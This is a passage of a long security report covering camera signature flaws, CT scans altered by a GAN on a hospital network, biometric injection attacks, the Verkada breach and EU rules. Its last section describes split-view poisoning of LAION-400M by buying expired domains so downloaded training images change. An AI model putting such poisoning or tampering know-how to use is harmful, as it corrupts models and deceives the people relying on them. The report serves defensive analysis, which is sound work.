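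Time stamps are also meant to separate valid signatures from invalid ones after a revocation. Suppose a thief steals a camera's key on 10 September and the issuer revokes the certificate from that date. The signature on a picture stamped on 5 September is still valid, but one stamped on 15 September is not. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* therefore concludes that checkers do not need to query an online service.

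That reasoning fits a stolen key better than Nikon's flaw, which was present from launch. A forger could have obtained a genuine timestamp on 1 September, before Nikon revoked any certificates. C2PA also allows a manifest to include a saved OCSP reply confirming that the certificate was in good standing, and a checker may accept the timestamp and saved reply without a fresh query. A forgery with both could keep passing after the revocation. To stop it, the issuer would have to backdate the revocation to the launch, and checkers would have to make a fresh query. Horshack's pictures evidently lacked this protection, because they failed as soon as he forced the query.

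Golaszewski and colleagues found that nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp, so an attacker can replace the stamp without breaking the signature. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the attacker cannot make a picture seem older. However, the attacker could still put a stamp from this week on a photograph of last year's flood, and the checkers in the study displayed altered dates without a warning.

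### Cameras and approvals in late 2026

Nikon had still not restored the service on 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Meanwhile, the company was adding storage and image sharing to the cloud service through which it had issued the certificates.

Other makers still sell devices that sign pictures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies Leica's M11-P, from October 2023, as the first consumer camera to do so. According to The Phoblographer, Leica uses a dedicated chip for signing, while most other makers rely on firmware. Google's Pixel 10 phone also signs its pictures. Some of Sony's Alpha and FX cameras can sign still images only, and Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* lists the licence at $24.99 a year. *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera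 Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (Pageau, 2 December 2026) reported the launch of Camera Verify, a Sony service that lets photographers publish the result of an authenticity check as a web page.

C2PA's FAQ says that only products approved by its conformance programme can now get certificates from the authorities on its trust list. According to Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants must sign a legal agreement and document their product's security, including how it creates and stores keys and how it resists misuse. The programme has two assurance levels, and each product's certificate contains its level so that a checker can read it. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* names the Pixel 10 as the first device to reach the higher level.

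C2PA froze its older, interim trust list on 1 January 2026, but the certificates on it, which date from before the programme, remain valid until they expire. The public checking tool was still using the interim list after the freeze.

The programme might well have approved the Z6 III, because a maker can describe its key storage accurately without mentioning multiple exposure. Golaszewski and colleagues write that certification depends largely on what applicants report about themselves, and that nobody examines the product's source code or behaviour. Slides from November 2025 by LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation project, also describe the interim programme as based on self-assertion. They show plans for independent assessment and four assurance levels in the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark after the date.

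Heise online's commentary proposed that camera makers jointly check new firmware for such gaps, even if this delays a product. Those checks would address the Nikon flaw more directly than paperwork on keys, since Horshack found the flaw within a week using functions described in the camera's manual.

Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA standard adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That advice is sound if the manifest check is the only evidence, but a newsroom that also knows the photographer is in a better position.

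### Real photographs of misleading things

Even a camera without Nikon's flaw will sign a photograph of a computer screen. The signed claim that the camera took the picture is true, but a viewer may mistake the scene on the screen for a real one. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that valid provenance does not prove that the content is true. How much a viewer should believe the content depends on how much they trust the signer.

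Sony tries to detect photographs of screens by recording depth information at the moment of capture, which can show whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a display. This is Sony's own description, not a test result. If the check works, a forger has to build a scene instead of displaying one, which is harder but quite possible with actors or a model. The check also can't detect a false caption on a genuine picture, and Sony says that Camera Verify does not establish whether claims about what a photo shows are true.

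Heise online's commentary argues that photographing a screen is a weaker attack than people suppose, because the manifest can also record who took the picture, where and when. A picture of the American president is not very credible if an unknown person took it in a distant village. This is right about well-known photographers, whose reputation supports the picture, but less convincing about location. The standard lets makers leave parts of a file out of the hash so that people can later remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the location, and Golaszewski and colleagues changed it to a false one without a conforming checker detecting the change. A forger could therefore photograph a screen at home and change the recorded location to Washington.

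### When there is no manifest

Removing a manifest is much easier than forging one. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the design does not protect against complete removal. Manifests are also often removed by accident. Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading pictures strip them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

A missing manifest on the open web is therefore almost no evidence of forgery. Suppose that signing cameras take 5 per cent of the genuine photographs on a website, and a tenth of those keep their manifests through the upload. Then 99.5 per cent of the genuine photographs have no manifest. Even if every forgery also lacks one, finding no manifest multiplies the odds of forgery by only about 1.005 (1/0.995). *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) likewise says that missing credentials leave the origin unresolved.

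An invisible watermark can sometimes help recover the lost record. The camera or editing program encodes a reference number in slight changes to the pixels, and a copy of the manifest is stored online. The number can survive a screenshot that destroys the manifest, so a checker can use it to fetch the copy. Young and colleagues consider this combination promising if a secure system created and signed the manifest. Nikon and the news agency AFP announced work on a watermark in January 2024, but heise online found no timetable for it. A perceptual hash can also lead to a stored manifest, but Young and colleagues rule it out for high-confidence results.

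Attackers can also exploit the public's trust in these signals to discredit a real picture, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, someone might change a patch of sky in a genuine news photograph with an AI tool that signs its output, then circulate the result. The manifest would correctly record the AI edit, and many viewers might dismiss the whole scene as fake. The study recommends that checkers show which part of the picture changed.

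A missing manifest is much more informative in a system whose owner controls every camera. Suppose a police department's plate readers all sign their photographs, and 99.9 per cent of genuine uploads reach the archive with the manifest intact. If an intruder cannot sign photographs, a missing manifest multiplies the odds that a photograph came from an intruder by a thousand. The archive can reject an unsigned photograph or set it aside for a person to examine. It has to check each photograph on arrival, before any program changes the hash by cropping or resizing the picture for a model, and query the revocation status every time. These queries don't reduce privacy in a closed system, since the department already knows whose cameras they are.

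## CT scans altered on a hospital network

A hospital owns its scanners, its archive and the screens radiologists use, so it could require every image to carry a valid signature. In *CT-GAN*, an Israeli team (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) tested what can happen without that requirement. They intercepted a CT scan inside a working hospital that had agreed to the test. Separately, they built software that adds signs of lung cancer to a scan or removes them, and it fooled three radiologists almost every time.

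### From scanner to archive

A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and software turns them into cross-sections of the body called slices. A lung scan may have 600 slices of 512 by 512 points, or more than 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A technician runs the scanner from a workstation, typically a Windows PC, which sends the finished scan to the hospital's image archive. A radiologist later fetches the scan and opens it in a viewing program.

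Machines from different makers can exchange scans because they follow DICOM, a standard from the 1980s that defines a file format and a set of network commands. A DICOM file contains the image, the patient's name and date of birth, and details of the examination. Before sending files, the workstation requests a connection to the archive, and the request includes a short name for each machine. If the archive accepts, the workstation sends the files with the C-STORE command. Viewing programs use other commands to search the archive and retrieve scans.

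The names are used to route messages and don't verify who is connecting. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that they cross the network as plain text and that anyone can copy them. DICOM also provides for passwords, encryption and digital signatures, but all are optional, so a hospital can comply fully with the standard without using any of them.

### The test in the hospital

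Mirsky and colleagues took 30 seconds to hide a small computer on the connection between the scanner's workstation and the archive. They then scanned a medical dummy instead of a patient, and the computer captured the scan.

The workstation sent one copy of the scan to an internal web viewer without encryption. It sent another to the archive over TLS, but to the team's surprise, that copy was readable too. The version of TLS in use has optional modes that check messages for changes without encrypting them, which may explain this. If so, someone tapping the cable could have read the archive's copy but not altered it undetected. According to the paper's abstract, the team also manipulated scans on the network, but the paper's written account of the test describes only the interception.

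Within ten minutes the device had also collected the user names and passwords of more than 27 staff, which other hospital systems were sending unencrypted.

The team asked the archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, about the missing encryption. The supplier replied that its hospitals did not turn on encryption because "it is not common practice". Some hospitals have old scanners and databases that cannot encrypt. Others assume that a network with no direct connection to the internet doesn't need encryption.

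### How the software changed a scan

The software is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. The generator received a small cube from a real lung scan with the centre blanked out, and was trained to fill the gap so well that the discriminator could not distinguish the result from the original. It learned to connect the tissue it generated to the surrounding blood vessels and lung wall.

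The team trained two generators of the same design on different examples, one to add cancer and the other to remove it. They trained the first only on nodules (small round growths) 10 to 16 millimetres across, a size that may indicate cancer, so it learned to fill any gap with a large nodule. They trained the second only on nodules under 3 millimetres, which are usually harmless, so it learned to fill gaps with tissue that looks healthy. All the examples came from 888 scans in a free research collection. Only 169 nodules were suitable for the first generator, so the team made flipped, shifted and rotated copies to reach 11,323.

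The program alters a scan by cutting out a cube, using a generator to refill its centre and blending the cube back in. The cube has 32,768 voxels, about 0.02 per cent of a large lung scan. The rest of the scan is unchanged, so the patient's anatomy still matches any earlier scans.

Simply pasting real tumours into healthy scans does not work nearly as well. A radiologist identified all ten scans the team altered this way, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways, and their grain did not match the surrounding tissue.

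### What the radiologists and the software missed

The three radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. They first diagnosed 80 complete lung scans without knowing that some had been altered. The program had added cancer to 30 and removed it from another 30. The remaining 20 were untouched, and half of those showed real cancer. All 80 came from the research collection, so none had passed through the hospital's network.

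The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The table shows the number of readings in which the tampering produced the wrong diagnosis.

| Reader | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, before the warning | 89 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Screening software | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Radiologists, after the warning | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

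Mirsky and colleagues summarise the first row as 99 and 94 per cent, but their patient-by-patient results give 90 per cent for removals. They also write that the screening software, which had won a million-dollar competition in 2017, misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered, but their detailed results show that it still found cancer in four patients after the program had tried to remove it. These discrepancies are small compared with the effect of the tampering. On untouched scans the same radiologists missed one cancer in 30 readings and raised no false alarms, so carelessness does not explain their errors on the altered ones.

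The radiologists agreed that a third of the fake cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up. One radiologist noticed odd noise where the program had removed a nodule, but nobody reported anything else unusual.

Warning the radiologists about tampering helped with added cancers, where the share of wrong diagnoses fell from 99 to 60 per cent. The size of the benefit is uncertain because 60 per cent is only nine of 15 readings. A standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 36 to 80 per cent, and even that is too narrow because the three radiologists read the same five scans. There is no good evidence that the warning helped with removals. The radiologists spotted 2 of 30 removed nodules and wrongly suspected a removal in 5 untouched places, so a warning may also lead doctors to doubt real scans.

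An attacker today might not need to train a model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MedForge* that image editors controlled by written instructions can now add lesions to real scans or remove them, and their test collection covers 19 conditions. For *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two general-purpose image models to produce X-rays of diseased chests. Four radiologists, asked to judge whether each image was real, recognised 56.1 per cent of the fakes made from text alone but only 34.0 per cent of those made from a real X-ray of a healthy person, which is closer to what a tamperer would do.

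RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a larger study, in which 41 per cent of 17 radiologists noticed the AI-generated X-rays without prompting. Once they knew that fakes were present, they classified 75 per cent of the images correctly. Both studies used flat X-rays generated entirely by a model, so their figures do not apply to small edits in a CT scan. But they suggest that radiologists have not learned to catch fakes since 2019.

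### What encryption and signatures would have stopped

Proper encryption between the workstation and the archive would have prevented the hidden device from reading the data or altering it unnoticed. Each machine has to check the other's certificate, though. Otherwise, a device on the cable could impersonate each machine to the other and decrypt everything they exchange.

Encryption in transit protects a scan for the seconds or minutes it spends on the cable, but not during the years it is stored in the archive. Someone with one of the stolen passwords might reach the archive over an encrypted connection. A signature made at the scanner stays with the file, so a viewing program can check it whenever a radiologist opens the scan.

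| Where someone alters the scan | Encrypted connection | Signature made at the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| On the cable | Prevents it | Reveals it |
| In the archive | No effect | Reveals it |
| At the scanner, before signing | No effect | No effect |
| In the viewing program, after the check | No effect | No effect |

Mirsky and colleagues consider such a signature the best way to detect their attack. DICOM files already have a place for one and some suppliers offer the feature, but the team had never seen an archive use signatures. In March 2026, RSNA was still recommending signatures at capture, which suggests that they remain rare.

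The signing should happen as close as possible to the step that computes the slices, because a scanner's workstation, like the Nikon camera, could sign whatever its software passed to it. The signature should also cover the patient's identity and the date. If it covered only the voxels, an attacker could file a sick person's genuine, signed scan under a healthy person's name. However, a signature that covered the name would fail whenever a clerk corrected a misspelling, so the archive would have to sign each correction itself.

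Old scanners that cannot sign their images are a bigger obstacle, because a missing signature suggests tampering only if the viewing program has a record of which scanners always sign.

Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, note that an expired certificate can stop medical devices from communicating. They suggest that the benefits of encrypting a hospital's internal traffic may not outweigh that risk. The objection is weaker against signatures, because a viewing program can still show the doctor a scan that fails the signature check, along with a warning.

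### Imaging servers on the open internet

Nobody has published a count of hospitals that encrypt or sign scans internally. Researchers have instead counted the DICOM servers that anyone can reach over the internet. Three recent studies reported different totals, but all found that encryption is rare.

Brüggemann and colleagues found 9,141 DICOM services in October 2025. Only 4.6 per cent supported TLS, and about a third of those used a weak or insecure cipher. About 1,780 services gave access to patient records without a login. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves counted 3,627 servers in November and December 2025. Five of these used the port reserved for DICOM over TLS, though others may have run TLS on a different port. Yaben and colleagues began with 6,646 apparent servers in January 2026 and discarded 2,625 as decoys or other false positives. Of the rest, 3,979 accepted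 a connection without credentials, and none of those used encryption.

Much of the difference is probably due to decoys, which are fake servers that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Brüggemann and colleagues did not filter them out, and 13 of the 26 operators who answered their questionnaire volunteered that their system was a decoy. The lower counts are therefore the better guide to the number of real systems, and not all of those belong to hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals, plus several to clinics.

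Testing DICOM software is a better way to learn about a well-run hospital's internal network than studying servers that should never have been on the internet. Yaben and colleagues installed six DICOM products from five companies, and none required a login for DICOM connections or encrypted its traffic by default. Unless an administrator has changed the settings, scans inside a hospital that uses such products probably still travel unencrypted, as they did in 2019.

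Brüggemann and colleagues sent operators notices covering 5,806 machines, but four weeks later the number of exposed DICOM hosts had fallen by only 150.

An exposed server that accepts C-STORE commands from strangers would let them add false scans, but there is little sign that anyone has. Yaben and colleagues ran two decoys for 324 days and recorded 15 attempts to list every patient, 12 of them from one academic institution. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* presents a hypothetical breach in which intruders plant 47 synthetic images in a hospital's archive. None of these studies documents an attacker altering a real patient's scan.

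### Software that looks for altered scans

Without a digital signature, a hospital can check a scan for tampering only by examining the image itself. In *M3Dsynth*, Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) used three kinds of generative model to make 8,577 altered lung scans, and showed that detectors trained on such examples could find the changes. Changes are harder to detect when they were made with a model whose output was not in the detector's training data.

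In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on scans altered by one generative model and tested it on scans altered by others, including CT-GAN. The detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen altered scan higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, averaged 92.0 per cent, against 82.9 per cent for the best earlier method. The detector was much worse at locating the alteration. On average, the region it marked and the true region shared only 42.4 per cent of their combined volume.

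That is progress, but all the scans came from the collection Mirsky and colleagues had used, and Pontorno and colleagues have not yet tested other parts of the body or data from several hospitals. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, cautions that compression, resizing and unfamiliar scanners can change a detector's performance outside the laboratory.

Altered scans are also likely to be rare, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose one scan in 10,000 is altered, and a detector catches 90 per cent of altered scans but wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine ones. It would flag more than 1,000 genuine scans for every altered one it caught, and radiologists would soon ignore it. Such a detector is more useful for examining a scan that someone already has reason to doubt.

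### Prepared video in place of a camera

Banks and other services that check identity remotely face a similar substitution. A new customer films their face with a phone, and software compares it with the photograph on an identity document and looks for signs of a live person. In a presentation attack, a fraudster holds a screen showing someone else's face up to the camera. Good software detects the screen easily, which pushes fraudsters to bypass the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. In an injection attack, they feed a prepared video into the system as if the camera had recorded it. The video then loses little or no quality, and there is no screen to detect, according to slides published by NIST.

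Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* reports a testing specialist's advice that defenders look both for signs that the video did not come from the camera and for signs that the face is fake. The first check resembles checking a scanner's signature, and the second resembles looking for altered voxels. The first is harder for a bank than for a hospital, because the phone belongs to the person the bank is checking, who may be the attacker.

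The long-standing international standard for testing, ISO/IEC 30107, covers only presentation attacks. Europe's standards body, CEN, published a specification for injection attacks, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). It does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, so a pass does not certify that a phone protects its video cryptographically. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the laboratory iBeta now tests products against the European specification and that an international standard should follow in 2027.

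Public results are scarce and come mainly from vendors. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* states that the company's product blocked every injection attempt during 40 days of independent testing, while rejecting 1.3 per cent of genuine users. At that rate, a bank with 100,000 honest applicants would reject 1,300 of them at the first attempt. The perfect blocking rate covers only the attacks the testers tried, and fraudsters will try others.

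## Verkada video opened with an administrator account

Verkada, a Californian company, sells security cameras to schools, hospitals, offices and other organisations. The cameras connect to its cloud service, Command, where customers can watch live video, play recordings and search for people by face or clothing colour. In March 2021 an intruder logged in to the support tools that Verkada's staff used with Command, and had access to customers' cameras for more than a day. Command decrypted the video and sent it to the intruder's browser, so the intruder did not have to steal a camera or tap a cable. There is no sign that the intruder altered any video.

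### From a support server to the cameras

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) gives the government's account. Verkada settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has decided whether they are true. Verkada's own incident report, *Summary* (2021), gives the same main sequence of events and adds technical detail.

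Verkada's support staff used a server to run scripts on many cameras at once. If a customer complained of dark pictures, for example, a script could adjust the exposure on all of that customer's cameras. The Department alleges that Verkada failed to take proper precautions during a scheduled update, leaving the server vulnerable. Verkada described the server as misconfigured and exposed to the internet.

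Scripts run without anyone typing a password, so the server needed its own way to log in as an administrator. It apparently stored the password in encrypted form and had permission to decrypt it through KMS, Amazon's key service. After breaking in on 8 March, the intruder used that permission to get the password.

The intruder then logged in to a web interface that let support staff and engineers use Command as if they were a particular customer. The Department says the account had "Super Admin" privileges. The intruder used it to see patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, young children playing, and prisoners in their cells. According to Verkada, the intruder also opened 87 video archives, ran 15 searches for images of people, and sent commands to 25 cameras.

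The Department and Verkada disagree about how far the intruder got. The Department alleges that the intruder had "unfettered access" to Verkada's entire network and stole scrambled customer passwords. Verkada says that the intruder did not reach the rest of its internal network, and that it found no evidence of access to the database holding those passwords. Verkada's *Security Update* (2021) reports that the security firm Mandiant's findings were consistent with the company's own. This gives Verkada's account some support, although Verkada's lawyers had hired Mandiant.

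Verkada had already received two warnings. In December 2020 another intruder took over a different server after an employee failed to restore its security settings, and Verkada did not notice until Amazon told it more than two weeks later. The firm that investigated recommended replacing credentials, ending account sharing and improving alerts. In February 2021, the month before the breach, a consultancy reported serious gaps in Verkada's monitoring and its handling of administrative privileges.

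### What the 150,000 and the 97 count

The Department says that the intruder had access to more than 150,000 live cameras. Verkada's figure of 97 affected customers covers organisations whose pictures the intruder opened or may have copied, and one organisation can have hundreds of cameras.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 150,000 | Live cameras the administrator account could open |
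| 4,530 | Cameras that the intruder may have opened through Command |
| 97 | Customers whose video or images the intruder saw or may have copied |
| 25 | Cameras to which the intruder sent commands |

Verkada's count of 97 customers combines 68 whose accounts the intruder entered through Command and 29 whose image files were on the support server. Nobody knows whether the intruder took those 29 customers' files. The server held 12 gigabytes of scripts and logs, and its network records show 4 gigabytes leaving. Verkada assumed that the intruder took everything, which is sensible because compression can easily shrink text logs to a third of their size.

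The figure of 4,530 cameras is also an upper limit, since it includes any camera that sent even a thumbnail to the intruder's browser. Counting thumbnails as viewing in the same way, Verkada put the average viewing time at 11 minutes per camera. That makes about 830 hours of viewing in the roughly 29 hours that the intruder is known to have had access, an average of nearly 30 cameras at once. Much of this was probably pages of small previews that nobody watched closely.

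The intruder opened at most about 3 per cent of the cameras within reach, and nothing in either account suggests that a security control protected the rest. A hospital that wants to know whether someone saw its patients needs the count of cameras opened, but the 150,000 cameras within reach are the more relevant figure for judging the system's design.

### Why encryption did not help

Encryption at rest does not stop someone using a stolen account, because the cloud service decrypts a recording for any account with permission to view it. Encryption in transit does not stop them either, because it only protects the video from interception by others. Elisa Costante, a security expert quoted by Fortune (2021), found it worrying that the hack had simply used valid credentials.

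The Department lists inadequate encryption among Verkada's failures. A stronger cipher would not have helped here or protected the Flock camera that stored its own key. Encryption failed to protect the administrator's password for a similar reason. KMS decrypted the password because the request came from an authorised server.

Verkada had advertised "end-to-end encryption", which usually means that only the two endpoints, here the camera and the customer, can decrypt the video. If Verkada's system had worked that way, neither its support staff nor someone using their account could have watched customers' video.

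### Where each control would have broken the chain

Network separation could have stopped the first step of the attack. If the support server had accepted connections only from a private staff network, an outsider could not have reached its flaw directly from the internet. Verkada's report stresses that the server contained no production systems, but the server held a password to them, so keeping it separate from them inside the company gave little protection.

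Customers also need to keep cameras separate from their other systems, because an intruder who controls a camera can use it to attack the rest of the building's network. Cloudflare, an internet company, had Verkada cameras in five offices. Graham-Cumming (2021) wrote in *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* that the intruder ran commands on some of them and tried to reach an administration page that did not exist. Cloudflare does not trust devices just because they are on its office network, so the cameras gave the intruder no more access than the office wifi would have. This protected Cloudflare's other systems but not its video.

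**Least privilege** means giving each account only the rights its job requires. A script that adjusts exposure has to change image settings, but it does not need to display the video. With an account limited this way, the intruder could still have done serious harm by darkening thousands of cameras, but could not have watched a patient. A few more powerful accounts would remain, because some support staff need to see a customer's video to diagnose a problem with it.

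**Multi-factor login** requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, and might have stopped the intruder at the support interface. But a script cannot press a button on a security key, and companies often exempt the accounts that scripts use. *Security incident at Verkada*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), reports that the stolen credentials bypassed Verkada's login system, including its two-factor check. A second factor would therefore have helped only if the interface had required it of every account and refused the script's credentials. The Department faults Verkada for not requiring multi-factor login on all its systems, but does not include it among five examples of measures that it says would have prevented or limited the breach.

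**Time-limited access with the customer's consent** would have kept the intruder out of any customer's account without a current approval. A customer with a faulty camera might approve a support visit for 24 hours, and Command would block support staff from that account at any other time. If one in a hundred of Verkada's roughly 6,000 customers had an approval open, the intruder could have used the stolen account to enter about 60 customers' accounts instead of all of them. Command itself has to enforce the rule, since an administrator who can approve their own visits is not restricted by it.

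**Customer-held keys** would have made stored recordings useless to the intruder. The design would match the public-key scheme suggested for Flock's cameras, except that the customer rather than the maker would hold the private key. But Command could no longer search the recordings for a face, and a customer who lost the key would lose the recordings. Live video would be less safe than stored recordings. Graham-Cumming describes the intruder's access to the cameras as a remote root shell, which normally gives complete control of a device, and someone with that control might capture the picture before the camera encrypts it.

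**Automatic alarms based on access logs** could have shortened the intrusion, though they would not have prevented it. Cloudflare's timeline starts with access to its cameras at 14:51 UTC on 8 March. Verkada learned of the breach at about 18:00 the next day, after a journalist asked for comment, and cut off access within two hours. An alarm might have gone off as soon as one support account began opening cameras at dozens of unrelated organisations.

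At 00:29 on 9 March, the intruder began downloading two recordings of Cloudflare's San Francisco lobby. Verkada would have prevented the downloads if it had responded to an alarm within nine hours of the first access. Cloudflare normally deletes video after 30 days, but it had kept these recordings for nearly eight months for a theft investigation.

Cloudflare's monitoring had recorded the cameras' unusual connections, but nobody there acted on them until the breach was in the news. Logs are still useful afterwards for working out what an intruder took, but Verkada's were too limited to show exactly how much live video the intruder had seen.

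Account controls also depend on the server checking, each time an account requests a video, that the account is allowed to see that video. In July 2021, after Verkada had made repairs, an outside assessor found a part of its system that let attackers retrieve other organisations' video without authorisation. An attacker using this flaw would not have needed an administrator account.

### The 2024 order

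The case ended with the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), which a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed on 4 September. Verkada had to set up a security programme within 60 days and must maintain it for 20 years. Staff and contractors may have only the access their jobs require, and they must use a phishing-resistant multi-factor login, or an equivalent approved in writing, to reach personal information. The company must also encrypt personal information, divide up its networks, monitor them for unusual activity, and hire someone to run a penetration test at least once a year.

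The order covers most of the controls that could have stopped the intruder, but not the two that would limit Verkada's own access to its customers' video. It sets no rule on who must hold the encryption keys, and it does not require a customer's consent before support staff access the video.

An independent assessor has to examine the programme over the first 180 days and then over each two-year period. The first two-year period runs until March 2027. The assessor may not rely mainly on the word of Verkada's managers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that investigated Verkada, can reject the company's choice of assessor. Verkada had to send the FTC the first assessment, but has to send later ones only on request.

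Verkada also paid a civil penalty of $2.95 million for its marketing emails, not for the breach. The FTC said that the company had sent more than 30 million commercial emails in three years and had, among other things, ignored requests to unsubscribe. The penalty was the largest the agency had obtained under the US law on commercial email. In its statement on the settlement, Verkada emphasised that it had paid no fine for the security incident and said it disagreed with the FTC's allegations. The breach did lead to two decades of outside supervision, but the size of the penalty doesn't indicate how much a regulator would fine a company for exposing hospital video.

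### Duties on makers in the European Union

The American government brought its case three years after the event, under a general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The European Union has set more specific duties for anyone who sells there, including foreign companies. Only the first duty in the table applied in December 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | 11 September 2026 |
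| AI Act, Article 15: listed high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and other main duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15: AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a network, which includes most modern cameras. A maker must report a severe incident affecting a product's security within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. The first two deadlines also apply when a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, but the final report is then due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The maker must also tell affected users.

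Reports go through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, guidance from the Irish government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC Ireland), the reporting duty extends to older products still on sale.

An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive data. The Verkada breach would almost certainly have qualified, since the intruder watched customers' video and ran commands on the cameras. Verkada learned of the breach on the evening of 9 March 2021, so the early warning would have been due on 10 March, the fuller notification on 12 March, and the final report by about 12 April. Verkada began telling affected customers within six hours and published its report on 7 April, though it corrected some numbers on 23 April and again in May. The deadlines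 would have changed little, because they run from when a maker learns of an incident, and Verkada had no alarm to alert it sooner.

The Act's main duties will include secure design. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* notes that some products may need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The list of "important" products reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company, includes security cameras, but under smart home products. A camera made for offices or police departments might therefore fall into the ordinary class, where the law firm CMS says makers can certify their own products.

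Article 15 of the AI Act covers the model as well as the device, and requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* says providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

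The article asks the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness but does not mention measuring cybersecurity, so a provider cannot look up how much resistance to poisoning is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal and technical analysis, also identifies shortcomings in these provisions.

The article was due to apply to listed high-risk uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed it, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. A system that identifies people in a crowd by their faces is on the high-risk list. Software that only reads licence plates is not biometric, so it would count as high-risk only if it fell under another heading.

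Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore install a face recognition system in November 2027 and run it for years without having to meet Article 15.

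## How images in the LAION-400M training set could be replaced

The Verkada intruder needed an administrator's password. Someone who wants to change the images that a vision model learns from may need only to register a web address that its owner has given up. Many large training sets are lists of links to pictures on other people's websites, and whoever controls a website decides what its links return. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this and how little it would cost. They called the method split-view poisoning, because the people who compile a dataset see one picture at an address and the people who download it later see another. (The same paper covers malicious edits timed to land just before Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which is an attack on text.)

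### Links instead of pictures

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-400M in 2021. The dataset lists the web addresses and captions of about 408 million images. To train a model on it, a developer downloads the list and runs a program that fetches each image from its original website. The most popular such program, *img2dataset*, takes three and a half days to fetch the whole list, according to its documentation (Beaumont, 2021).

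Dataset makers publish links instead of images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. For LAION-400M, storage is probably the least important reason. By default, img2dataset shrinks each picture to 256 by 256 pixels. A million pictures of that size take up about 30 gigabytes, so the whole set would need about 12 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Copyright is a bigger obstacle. LAION's *Questions, answered* stresses that the organisation stores and distributes no original images, and that European and German law lets anyone publish such collections of links for research.

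Even if LAION signed the list, the pictures at the listed addresses could still change, because the signature would show only that nobody had edited the addresses or captions.

### What $60 would buy

People rent domain names, such as example.com, usually by the year. If the owner stops paying, the name eventually goes back on sale, and the next buyer can put any file at the old addresses. Encryption in transit does not prevent this, because a TLS certificate confirms that a server belongs to whoever controls the domain, which is now the buyer. Carlini and colleagues had no trouble getting valid certificates for the domains they bought.

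To find out how much of each dataset was hosted on domains that were for sale, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was selling, left out those held by speculators, and ranked the remaining domains by the number of images per dollar.

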